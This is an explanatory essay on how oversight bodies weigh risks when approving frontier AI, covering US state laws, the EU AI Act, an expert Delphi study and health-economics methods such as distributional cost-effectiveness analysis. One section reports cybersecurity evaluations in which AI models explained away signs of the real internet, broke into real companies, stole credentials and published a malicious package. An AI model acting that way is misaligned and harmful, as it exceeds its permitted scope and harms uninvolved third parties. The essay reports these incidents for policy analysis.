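# Weighing whose risks count when approving increasingly capable AI systems

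## Approval decisions and the people they affect

An approval decision allows, restricts, delays or refuses the release or internal use of an AI system. Governments, regulators and courts make some of these decisions, and the companies that build the systems make many others, sometimes through an internal safety board. The oversight body is whoever makes or reviews the decision. Its task is difficult because the gains and losses fall on different people. The people who benefit most from a system may carry little of the risk, and some of those who carry the risk may never have heard of the system.

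An approval decision can come before the system exists. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a very large body of data. In November 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Anthropic wanted better security and better alignment (a closer match between what the model does and what its developers intend) than it then had, as quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). After training, a company often uses a model internally first, to write code or run experiments, and an oversight body can intervene at that point too. Public release comes last and draws the most attention. In September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, delayed the release of a model named GPT-6.1 Astra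 after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026).

In both cases the company decided about its own product. Some laws impose duties on developers above set thresholds of harm, but public bodies often lack the power to refuse approval. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's framework, including insufficient controls on training and internal deployment and a lack of powers to restrict or halt a release. Britain's AI Security Institute tests new models, but it is not a regulator and depends on the companies' voluntary cooperation.

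### Users, third parties and future people

Users can lose from a refusal as well as from an approval. On 12 June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. The order covered the company's own foreign employees, so it restricted internal use as well as release. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for every customer, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The government feared that hostile actors would "jailbreak" the models, or get past their guardrails against malicious use, according to Fortune (2026). It lifted the controls on Fable 5 after 18 days, and customers had the model back the next day, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Until then, customers went without a tool they had chosen, whether or not they posed any danger.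 If the order did any good, much of it went to the possible victims of an attack, who may never have used the models.

An AI system can harm third parties, meaning living people who did not choose to use it. Tests in 2026 provided unusually clear cases. Before releasing its models, Anthropic regularly measures how well they can attack computer systems. It uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to find hidden information. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the results of a search through 141,006 test runs.

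In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One was a security company's malware scanner, and the model used credentials from it to get into more of that company's infrastructure. A research model that Anthropic had not released scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it found evidence that the target was real. By the time Anthropic published, it had managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

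Anthropic at first attributed the incidents mainly to operational failure. In a later, fuller assessment, it withdrew that view and added a fourth incident, from January 2026. It concluded that the models had tended to explain away signs that they were on the real internet, and had continued the task even where this could do harm. It conceded that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe. According to ABC News, Google also confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test in May, and Meta disclosed a similar case. In June, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, though the government said no personal information had been accessed.

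The third parties here were the people who worked at those organisations or whose data was in their systems, and nobody had asked them. They also faced this danger during tests meant to inform a decision about release, so an oversight body that examined only the effects of public release would have missed them.

Future people are those not yet born when the decision is taken, including those who may never be born because of it. A decision to publish an open-weight model can affect them. A model's weights are the numbers it has learned in training. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can copy them and run the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee describes such models as difficult to control after release and wants stronger safeguards for irreversible releases. If a company publishes the weights of a dangerous model in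 2026, a child born in 2035 may face risks from the copies. The same child may also benefit from AI. The committee cites estimates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, and part of that would go to people who do not exist today.

### Everyday and catastrophic risk

The harms in these cases differ in size and kind. An everyday risk is a likely harm that does limited damage to each person affected, such as a fraud, a wrong diagnosis or a faked image. Much of this harm falls on third parties. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, prisoner-profiling software that disproportionately affects Black and minority ethnic people, systems that flag workers for discipline without reasonable cause, and cameras that scan faces in public places without consent. Although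 the harm to each person is limited, the total can be very large when one system runs in many places at once.

A catastrophic risk is a chance, usually small, that a single event harms very many people. The standard example is an AI system that helps someone build and release a biological weapon. An oversight body can count frauds and wrong diagnoses and revise its estimates of those risks each year, but it has no series of past AI catastrophes to count, so it must rely on argument, models, tests and expert judgement. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) warned of severe and possibly irreversible harms from powerful AI and noted that experts disagree about how probable they are.

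### What 272 experts judged

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) made the broadest recent attempt to put both kinds of risk on one scale and to ask who is exposed to them. Their paper, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, reports a Delphi study, in which a panel answers the same questions anonymously over several rounds. Between rounds, members see one another's answers and reasons and may revise their own. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three. The panel considered 24 risks, from discrimination and fraud to misaligned AI. For each risk in their own field, members spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and once assuming that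 governments and companies make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

The experts also rated the vulnerability and responsibility of seven types of actor on five-point scales. The seven were developers of general-purpose AI, developers of specialised AI, deployers (organisations that build AI into their own work or products), infrastructure providers, governance actors such as governments and standards bodies, users, and "affected stakeholders", meaning those indirectly affected by AI decisions or outputs. Vulnerability combined exposure to a risk with the harm an actor would suffer if it occurred. Responsibility combined obligation, capability and causal influence.

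The panel rated users and affected stakeholders as the most vulnerable, with median ratings of 4 to 5 for nearly every risk. Developers mostly scored 3 to 4, since lawsuits and lost reputation can hurt them, and infrastructure providers mostly scored 2. For responsibility, the panel gave general-purpose developers and governance actors 4 to 5 for most risks and affected stakeholders only 2 to 3. Saeri and colleagues point out that this split between vulnerability and responsibility is normal in aviation and pharmaceuticals, where mandatory standards, enforcement and liability push the responsible parties to protect the vulnerable ones. They judge such mechanisms to be nascent or absent for AI, where a developer that slows down for safety bears the competitive disadvantage itself while everyone benefits.

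Not everyone on the panel accepted the split. One member thought users should bear more responsibility than general-purpose developers, and compared the developer to a knife maker who would sell only blunt knives if held liable for stabbings. The analogy has some force for deliberate misuse, but none for the incidents at Anthropic, where the developer was running the model and no outside user was involved. More data would not settle the dispute, because disagreement about responsibility in the study was, as the researchers read it, largely about values.

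The study defines a "user" as any entity that relies on an AI system without changing it much, whether a bank or a private person. A panel member objected that when a bank denies a loan because of a biased system, the bank is the user but the applicant suffers. That applicant is a third party in the sense used here. High vulnerability for "users" therefore does not mean that those who choose AI bear most of the danger. None of the seven types covers future people, though a five-year study could include almost none except infants.

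The panel's experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if governments and companies carry on as they are. The scale defined a catastrophic outcome as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy. With pragmatic mitigation, five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. All 24 stayed at 5% or more.

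These figures are more useful for comparing risks than as forecasts. The experts rated only fields they had chosen to work in, some had volunteered, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than experienced forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but these are not directly comparable because the tournaments defined catastrophe much more strictly (800 million deaths in one of them). The study's definition of "catastrophe" also includes harms that build up across many events. Unemployment, for example, can cause more than $100 billion in losses through millions of separate redundancies, which is an everyday harm by the definitions above, despite the enormous total.

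### A comparison from health care

The Delphi study ranks dangers, but it did not examine what reducing them would cost or which benefits people would forgo, and anyone deciding on approval must consider both. Health care has a long-established procedure for this called health technology assessment, the systematic study of what a treatment achieves and what it costs, which informs a health system's choice of what to pay for. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) does this work. A medicines regulator first judges whether a drug is safe and effective enough to sell. A NICE committee of clinicians, economists, other specialists and lay members then considers whether the National Health Service should fund it, and compares the drug's benefit with what the same money would do for other patients.

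That comparison needs a common unit. The usual one is the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY: one year of life in full health, or an equivalent amount of time in worse health. Four years in a state of health that people value at half of full health make two QALYs. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new drug costs £3 million for 100 patients and gives each of them two extra years at three-quarters of full health. Each patient gains 1.5 QALYs and the group gains 150. Suppose also that the health service could spend the £3 million on earlier cancer diagnosis and gain 200 QALYs. Those 200 are the opportunity cost of the drug, the benefit given up because the money went there and not elsewhere. Funding it would leave the population 50 QALYs worse off, even though the drug works and 100 patients are grateful for it. (The totals do not show who gains and who loses, a gap that distributional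 cost-effectiveness analysis exists to fill.)

Delaying or withholding permission has an opportunity cost even when no budget is involved. During the 18 days without Fable 5, its customers couldn't do what they would have used it for, and delaying a model's training by six weeks postpones its benefits as well as its dangers.

The comparison with AI is useful because both kinds of body decide for a whole population and neither can wait for certainty. A NICE committee may have two or three years of trial data on a drug that patients will take for twenty. An oversight body for AI usually has less to go on. Bommasani and colleagues observe that medicine has stronger scientific foundations than AI and can rely on randomised trials, while the evaluation of AI models is not yet a rigorous science. Both bodies still have to choose, and delay also affects the people who are waiting.

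The comparison with drugs is limited, first, because the risks fall on different people. A drug mostly endangers the person who takes it, who also hopes to benefit and can usually refuse it. There are exceptions, such as antibiotics, whose overuse breeds resistant bacteria that infect other people. The owners of the 15 systems that ran Mythos 5's package had no chance to refuse, and they stood to gain nothing from the exercise the model was trying to solve.

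## Whose harms current AI rules count

Before an oversight body can compare gains with losses, it has to decide whose to count. Economists call this standing, a term borrowed from the law, where a person needs standing to sue. The stock answer in cost-benefit analysis, which many governments use to compare a policy's effects in money, is to add up the effects on everyone. Zerbe warns in *The concept of standing in benefit-cost analysis* that practice is more complex, because analysts have to decide whose preferences to count and which of those preferences to include.

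An AI law rarely mentions standing, but its drafters must decide what kind of harm, and how much of it, obliges someone to act. People whose harm does not qualify are not counted under that law.

### Foreigners, offenders and future people

Whittington and MacRae (1986), in *The issue of standing in cost-benefit analysis*, complained that analysts had paid too little attention to whose benefits they were counting. They named foreigners, illegal immigrants, foetuses and criminals as problem cases, and described four ways to have standing: a person can take part in the decision, have their preferences counted, have their welfare counted if they cannot express preferences, or be represented by someone they did not choose. The owner of a computer that an AI system attacks could in principle have standing in any of these ways, but a child who will be born in 2035 could have it only in the last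 two.

The American order of June 2026, which barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, shows how much an analysis can depend on whether it counts losses to foreigners. An analysis that gave standing only to American citizens would have put the loss to those users at zero and included only the losses to Anthropic and to other Americans who depended on the users' work.

Analysts usually leave the proceeds of crime out of the sum, because giving offenders standing for those gains produces a result that hardly anyone accepts. If criminals used an AI system to trick pensioners out of £10 million, their gain would cancel the pensioners' loss, and society's only net loss would be distress and wasted effort. Offenders still have standing for their other gains and losses, so the analysis should count the harm to a prisoner whom profiling software wrongly marks as dangerous. In *Who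 has standing in cost-benefit analysis?*, Trumbull (1990) tried to resolve several such cases by going back to the value assumptions behind the method.

Analysts have mostly included future people without explicitly deciding to. According to *The Social Discount Rate*, they traditionally did not distinguish between current and future citizens. The distinction starts to matter when an analyst discounts benefits separately for each individual, since someone born in 2060 waits only 20 years for a benefit that arrives in 2080, while someone already alive in 2026 waits 54 years from that date.

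### The social cost of carbon

Climate policy has the best-known figures on how a result can change depending on whose harms are counted. The social cost of carbon is the dollar value of the damage from one extra tonne of carbon dioxide, and American agencies have used it to judge whether a rule that cuts emissions is worth its cost. Under President Obama, they counted damage anywhere in the world and valued a tonne emitted in 2020 at about $50. Under the first Trump administration, they counted only damage inside the United States, and the value fell to about $7. Both figures are in 2018 dollars and use a discount rate of 3% a year.

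A rule that costs industry $20 for each tonne of emissions it avoids has a net benefit of $30 a tonne if harms to everyone count, but a net loss of $13 if only harms to Americans do. The first Trump administration also published a version of the estimate with a 7% discount rate, which lowered the value of avoiding a tonne to about $1. Legal Planet's *Whose interests count and how much* (2022) cites the higher rate as another reason for the low estimates, because it gives less weight to future generations. It adds that environmental statutes provide little guidance on the matter, so in practice each administration has been free to choose.

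A government can defend the domestic figure by arguing that its own citizens elect it and pay for its rules. But if every government reasons this way about a risk that crosses borders, the result can leave every country worse off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing an AI model brings its home country $20 million in benefits and causes $100 million in expected harm, spread evenly over ten countries including the home one. A government that counts only its own residents weighs $10 million of harm against $20 million of benefit and approves the model. If all ten governments approve one such model each, every country gains $20 million and suffers $100 million in expected harm. AI harms can spread this way because stolen model weights and malicious software cross borders about as easily as carbon dioxide does.

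### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) became law in September 2025, and other states have used it as a template. It covers developers of "frontier models" (general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations) and puts its heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These duties center on "catastrophic risk". *California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property.

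Two further conditions narrow the definition. The harm has to arise from a single incident, and the model has to have done something on a short list:

- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
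- evaded the control of its developer or user.

To meet the definition, a harm must fit the list as well as exceed a numerical limit. If a hospital's AI system recommended a wrong dose and 60 patients died, the harm would exceed the limit of 50 but, on a plain reading, still fall outside the definition, because medical error is not on the list.

A large developer must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and review its assessments when it decides to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. The law gives no official the power to refuse a release, and it lets each developer define its own capability thresholds.

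The definition is generous about whose harms count in one respect. It refers to "people" without any condition about where they live, so a victim in Lagos counts as much as one in Los Angeles. The legislature described the benefits more locally, and its opening findings cover what AI could do for Californians and their economy. Those findings also include the principle that policy should balance the technology's benefits against its material risks, which the legislature took almost word for word from Bommasani and colleagues. Yet none of the duties I have described requires a developer to weigh benefits against risks before a release.

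New York's legislators copied many of California's findings but left that one out. Their Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act first set its threshold at 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to the law firm DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The bill passed in June 2025 also banned large developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable" risk of such harm, a word that would have invited some comparison of risk with benefit. In March 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed a rewritten version. Its text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's definition of catastrophic risk, with a threshold of more than 50 people instead of 100, and replaces the ban with duties to publish and report. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier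 AI Developers* (2026) attributes the changes, which include the lower number of victims required, to alignment with California. The final version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Both states set a lower bar for reporting accidents than for catastrophic risk. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, and one bodily injury can be enough if it results from a loss of control or from tampering with a model's weights. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 would still probably not have qualified. The models injured nobody, and the damage was far below $1 billion. Nor did Anthropic describe a model deceiving its own developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk, which is the remaining ground for reporting. The organisations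 whose systems the models entered had a real grievance, but these definitions do not cover it. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, says California will need to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

California has started to add to the law. It has adopted what the governor's office describes as the country's first standards for independent AI audits (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules that revive parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November, his office announced the next steps towards mandatory standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting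 even stronger*, 2026). Whoever writes those standards will have to decide whose risks to count and how much risk is too much.

### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, counts many more kinds of harm. A "serious incident" under the Act can be the death of one person or serious harm to one person's health. It can also be serious damage to property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights. The Act may therefore count the harm to an applicant who is refused a loan by a biased system.

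For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act requires developers to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole. But the Act refers to effects on the Union market and risks at Union level, so a harm that fell wholly on people in Kenya or Brazil would be hard to fit under it. California's definition covers few kinds of harm but has no geographic limit.

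The Commission's code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can comply. It singles out four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers who sign it set their own criteria for an acceptable risk and justify them. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that the code also requires a safety margin to allow for weak tests, failing safeguards and abilities that emerge after the assessment. Developers may express a risk as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution. The code's examples include a range of probabilities set against a range of damage in euros, and a single word such as "moderate" or "critical". Developers can add a risk in euros to other risks, but it is hard to see how they could add one rated only "moderate".

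The Act also takes account of benefits, but not when a system is released. When the Commission considers adding a use of AI to the high-risk list, it must consider the size and likelihood of the benefits for individuals, groups and society. The rules on police use of live facial recognition come closest to requiring a full weighing of harms and benefits. Before officers use it in a public place, under one of the narrow exceptions to a general ban, they must consider both the harm that would follow if they did not use it and the consequences for the rights of everyone it affects, including passers-by.

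### A draft federal bill and a voluntary accord

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating among American lawmakers. Unlike the state laws, the bill would let the federal government block a model. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the risk must be foreseeable and imminent. It must also involve more than $1 billion in damage, or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to prove all this to a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. Because the risk must be imminent, the test excludes harm to nearly everyone not yet born.

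The draft is unusual in requiring the court to weigh harms. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the judge must consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft has no matching instruction about the harm to the public if the model stays available. This objection is partly answered by the fact that the court weighs these harms only after the government has shown an imminent risk of mass death or huge loss, so the judge already knows about the danger. But the draft lists the harms of a blocking order without guiding the judge on how far the risk exceeds that threshold, and a chance of 60 deaths calls for a different answer from a chance of 60 million.

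Hashim compares Anthropic's draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from July 2026. Both bills would require outside evaluators to assess models and would override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Anthropic's draft lets the evaluators certify themselves and gives the Commerce Department no power to set standards for what counts as safe. It is stronger than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape containment. After the criticism, Anthropic said its wording on state laws had been imprecise and promised to revise it.

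The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes it as a "morally binding" agreement between President Trump and the companies that relies largely on the companies to police themselves. To the extent that they do, each company still decides how much harm, and to whom, would stop a release.

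### A threshold is also a weight

TechSpot mocked the draft bill by remarking that 49 deaths and $999 million of damage are apparently no problem. Any threshold is open to that joke, since some case will always fall just short of it. A more serious objection concerns harms larger than those above the threshold.

Suppose that an AI system makes a million people ill for a day, so that each of them loses one day of healthy life. Together they lose 1,000,000 ÷ 365, or about 2,740 years. Now suppose that a cyberattack by an AI system kills 51 people who would each have had 40 more healthy years. They lose 51 × 40, or 2,040 years. The first loss is about a third larger, but only the second can count as catastrophic under SB 53, the RAISE Act or the draft bill. (Exactly 50 deaths would not do, because the texts say "more than".)

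An analyst who wanted to reach the same verdicts by adding up weighted losses would have to give each year lost in the attack at least 1.34 times the weight of a year lost to the illness. If more people fell ill, the ratio would have to be higher. If 100 million people each lost a day, the total would be about 274,000 years, but the illness would still fall below the threshold because a day in bed is not a serious injury. To fit every such case, the analyst would have to give time lost to these illnesses a weight of zero. No legislator voted for that weight, and the findings in SB 53 contain no argument for it, but a developer who works only to the definition will act as if the law had set it.

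The definition also gives a serious injury the same weight as a death. Its thresholds of 50 victims and $1 billion imply an exchange rate of about $20 million per victim. Because it measures damage by the price of what people own, $1 billion in damage could be 2,000 houses worth $500,000 each or 50,000 houses worth $20,000 each. A poor city would therefore have to lose 25 times as many homes as a rich suburb before its loss counted as a catastrophe. The definition doesn't distinguish between harms above the thresholds, so 51 deaths and the end of humanity belong to the same legal category, although the California legislature did say that developers' care should be proportional to the scale of the risk.

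### The case for thresholds

The drafters have a good case for a clear line, because it limits discretion. If an official could block any model whose harms seemed to outweigh its benefits, the official could also block one for political reasons and present the decision as a calculation. Hashim reads the draft bill as the work of a company that a capricious government had targeted, and the June order against Anthropic's models makes the worry easy to understand. Before spending a fortune on training, a developer also needs to know what will get it into trouble. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds imperfect but often necessary for similar reasons.

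Other laws cover smaller harms. Fraud is a crime whether or not the fraudster uses AI, and a hospital that kills patients with a wrong dose can face a negligence claim. Bommasani and colleagues point out that existing regulators can often deal with a newly discovered harm without new powers over AI, and that many states already have rules for automated decisions with legal consequences. The draft federal bill leaves child-safety and civil-rights laws in place. On this view, SB 53 gives no weight to the million sick people and leaves harms like theirs to other laws and regulators.

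I find this defence persuasive for harms that have an office to go to.

 

Other laws already cover discrimination in hiring and theft. They mostly don't cover a lost day of health, because each victim's claim is too small to be worth a lawsuit and no single regulator tracks the total. The need to limit discretion supports having a firm threshold, but not the current one in particular. A legislature could write an equally firm rule in years of life lost, or add a second trigger for harms that are small for each person but very large in total.

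SB 53's harm thresholds of 50 victims and $1 billion may not change as knowledge improves. Bommasani and colleagues advised policymakers to keep thresholds adaptable and to replace the measure itself where necessary. SB 53 requires a yearly review of its definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine the companies the law covers, but that review does not have to include the harm thresholds.

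### How companies decide

Since the state laws leave the acceptable level of risk to developers, and the European code asks developers to propose their own criteria, companies decide most releases under their own internal frameworks. At least on paper, these frameworks start from a broad view of whose interests count. Ziosi and colleagues cite an international standard for AI risk management that tells organisations to consider customers, suppliers, regulators, affected communities and society at large. Another standard, from the engineering body IEEE, uses self-driving cars as an example and lists pedestrians, taxi unions, parking enforcers and disability advocates among the stakeholders. But methods for involving such people remain limited, and the test a model has to pass reflects little of this range of interests.

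That test is usually a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the company must take further action. A company might decide that a model able to guide a novice through making a known biological weapon needs stronger safeguards before release. According to Ziosi and colleagues, some developers stop a release or further development when a model reaches a threshold, while others set a series of thresholds, each requiring stricter security. Regulators in aviation and nuclear power, by contrast, state their limits as probabilities of an accident or a death. A capability shows that a harm is possible, but the probability of that harm also depends on who wants to cause it and what defences are in place, which a test of the model alone doesn't reveal.

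A capability threshold does not show who would be harmed. A developer can learn that its model has crossed a threshold for cyberattacks without asking whether the likely targets are banks with large security teams or small clinics with none. Thresholds capture violations of rights even less well, because discrimination often depends on where and how somebody uses a system and may not show up in a measure of ability at all. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave out the safety margins that the European code requires.

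Many developers also consider marginal risk, which is the difference a model makes compared with some baseline. This makes sense because if a rival already offers an equally dangerous model to the same people, refusing the new one protects nobody and deprives its users of the benefits. Health economists compare a new drug with existing treatment for the same reason. The difficulty is choosing the baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found companies using human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own last model and competitors' models.

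When the baseline for judging a new model's risk moves with each release, a large total increase can go unnoticed. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious AI-assisted attack is 1%, and companies approve any model that raises the existing chance by no more than a tenth. If each model raises it by the full tenth, the chance is 1.1% after the first model, 1.21% after the second and about 2.6% after the tenth, even though every approval followed the rule. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. Competition makes it worse, since each company can use the others' models to excuse its own. A fixed baseline, such as the risk before any of these models existed, would expose the increase, but it would also count the first nine developers' increases against the tenth.

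Companies then decide separately whether each risk, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, is acceptable. They have no rule for combining these decisions. Suppose a company accepts any risk with less than a 1% chance of catastrophe, and a model has a 0.9% chance of causing one in each of four independent fields. The model passes all four assessments, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.991⁴, or about 3.6%. Someone who would die in any of the four catastrophes has no reason to care which field it came from.

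Other industries have ways of combining risks. The simplest is a weighted sum, and more elaborate methods account for risks that increase one another, as when a model that can break into computers also becomes harder to control. Ziosi and colleagues report that AI developers' frameworks often lack a rule for combining risks or leave it implicit, and that few researchers have examined whether other industries' methods would work for AI. Economic loss, death, eroded trust and violated rights have no obvious common unit. It is also unclear whether one unacceptable risk should be enough to reject a model that is safe in every other respect.

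The frameworks also treat benefits loosely. Meta's pairs risk assessments with benefit assessments, and Anthropic's has weighed the two in setting deployment standards, but Ziosi and colleagues caution that cost-benefit analysis works poorly under deep uncertainty and for harms that are hard to measure. One established principle would let a company increase risk in one place if it reduced risk by at least as much elsewhere. Applied to AI, that could justify a model that prevents many frauds against bank customers but slightly raises everyone's chance of dying in an epidemic. Total risk might well fall, but many of the people exposed to the added epidemic risk have no bank account and so would not benefit from the fraud prevention.

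## Measuring gains and losses group by group

A single total hides the added epidemic risk to people without bank accounts, so an oversight body will see it only if its analysis has a separate row for them. Distributional cost-effectiveness analysis (DCEA) is a method for filling in such rows. Asaria, Griffin and Cookson (2015), in *Distributional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, explain it using England's screening programme for bowel cancer. Analysts first model how each option changes the health of each group, then judge whether one distribution of health is better than another.

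### Bowel cancer screening

Every two years the National Health Service (NHS) posts a test kit to people aged 60 to 74. They post back three stool samples, and the NHS offers a colonoscopy to anyone who tests positive.

Asaria and colleagues started from the health people could expect without the programme, measured as a newborn's expected lifetime QALYs. They split the population into 20 groups by sex, by how deprived people's areas were (in fifths), and by whether an area was in the fifth with the most residents from the Indian subcontinent. Men in the least deprived areas could expect 72.2 QALYs and men in the most deprived areas 60.2. For women the figures were 74.8 and 63.2. National statistics did not use the same measure of ethnic mix, so the analysts assumed that ethnic mix made no difference to baseline health.

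The next step is to estimate the change that each option brings. Screening helps only those who return the kit. In areas with fewer residents from the Indian subcontinent, 66% of men in the least deprived fifth returned it, compared with 42% in the most deprived. Women returned it more often, but the gap was about as wide (73% and 50%). The analysts assumed that bowel cancer was equally common and severe in every group. They did account for people in deprived areas dying earlier from other causes, which means that preventing a cancer death there adds fewer years of life.

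They also modelled two ways of getting more kits back. A universal reminder, a letter endorsed by the patient's general practitioner, would cost £3.50 per person and raise uptake by 6 percentage points. A targeted reminder, with a personally signed letter and a tailored information pack, would cost £7 per person and raise uptake by 12 points. It would go only to the two most deprived fifths and to the areas with the most residents from the Indian subcontinent. Those groups make up roughly half the population, so the two schemes would cost about the same and bring back about the same number of extra kits, but from different people. The universal letter would produce about 1,000 more QALYs per million people, so the case for the targeted one depends on how much extra weight the worse off should get.

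The third input is the opportunity cost. Standard screening for a million people costs £72 million over their lifetimes. Asaria and colleagues assumed that the NHS could otherwise have produced one QALY for every £20,000, so funding the programme means losing 72,000,000 ÷ 20,000 = 3,600 QALYs elsewhere. They divided this loss equally among everyone in the modelled population. For example, one group of women made up 10% of that population, so they subtracted 360 QALYs from the group's gains.

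If the loss is divided equally, each person loses 0.0036 QALYs, or about 1.3 days of full health. A man who throws his kit away bears that loss without benefiting from screening, and so does a woman who dies at 55, before her first kit arrives. An analysis that followed only the people who returned their kits would miss both. After this loss is subtracted, screening still leaves every group better off on average, but men in the least deprived areas gain about 18 days of full health, while men in the most deprived areas gain about a week.

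### Who loses when the NHS spends money

Asaria and colleagues admit that the equal split of opportunity costs is convenient but "not evidence based". Love-Koh, Cookson and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Social Variation in the Health Effects*, replaced it with an estimate. They combined earlier research on how much health patients gain or lose in each of 23 disease areas when the NHS budget changes with records of 19 million episodes of hospital care, which show who uses care in each disease area. Much of the effect of a budget change comes through respiratory disease and mental health, where patients from deprived areas receive a large share of the care.

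They estimate that 26% of any loss falls on the most deprived fifth of the population and 14% on the least deprived. If the 3,600 QALYs were lost in these proportions, the most deprived fifth would lose about 950 and the least deprived about 500. An equal split would be 720 for each fifth. They assume that an episode of care benefits everyone equally. If better-off patients recover better, their method overstates the difference between the groups.

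A newer study shows how much this can matter. Premji, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Population Health and Health Inequality Impacts*, examined the NHS scan offered to men at 65 for a swelling of the body's main artery, which can burst and kill. They used the unequal split of opportunity costs and got these results, in QALYs:

| Fifth of the population | Gained from screening | Lost elsewhere in the NHS | Net |
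|---|---|---|---|
| Most deprived | 244 | 350 | −106 |
| Second | 323 | 291 | +32 |
| Third | 374 | 288 | +86 |
| Fourth | 331 | 212 | +120 |
| Least deprived | 370 | 185 | +185 |
| Total | 1,642 | 1,325 | +317 |

The programme passes an ordinary cost-effectiveness test, with a net gain of 317 QALYs, but it leaves the most deprived fifth worse off. Men in the most deprived areas are the most likely to have the condition, but only 67% of them attend the scan, compared with 83% in the least deprived areas, and fewer of them live to 65. Women, children and younger men in the same areas also lose other care. Premji and colleagues also modelled a programme in which every group had the best attendance and the shortest waits found anywhere, and the most deprived fifth still lost 65 QALYs.

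### Which differences are unfair

Before analysts measure inequality, somebody has to decide which differences in health count as unfair. Women in England can expect about 2.7 more QALYs than men in similar areas. If a decision-maker regards that gap as fair, the analysts remove it by giving women the figures they would have as men, which lowers the figure for a woman in the most deprived areas from 63.2 QALYs to 60.2. Only the differences due to deprivation and ethnic mix remain. Differences due to sex, deprivation and ethnic mix can each be judged fair or unfair, which gives eight possible sets of judgements, and data cannot settle which set is right. In the screening study, only the judgement about deprivation could change the choice of reminder.

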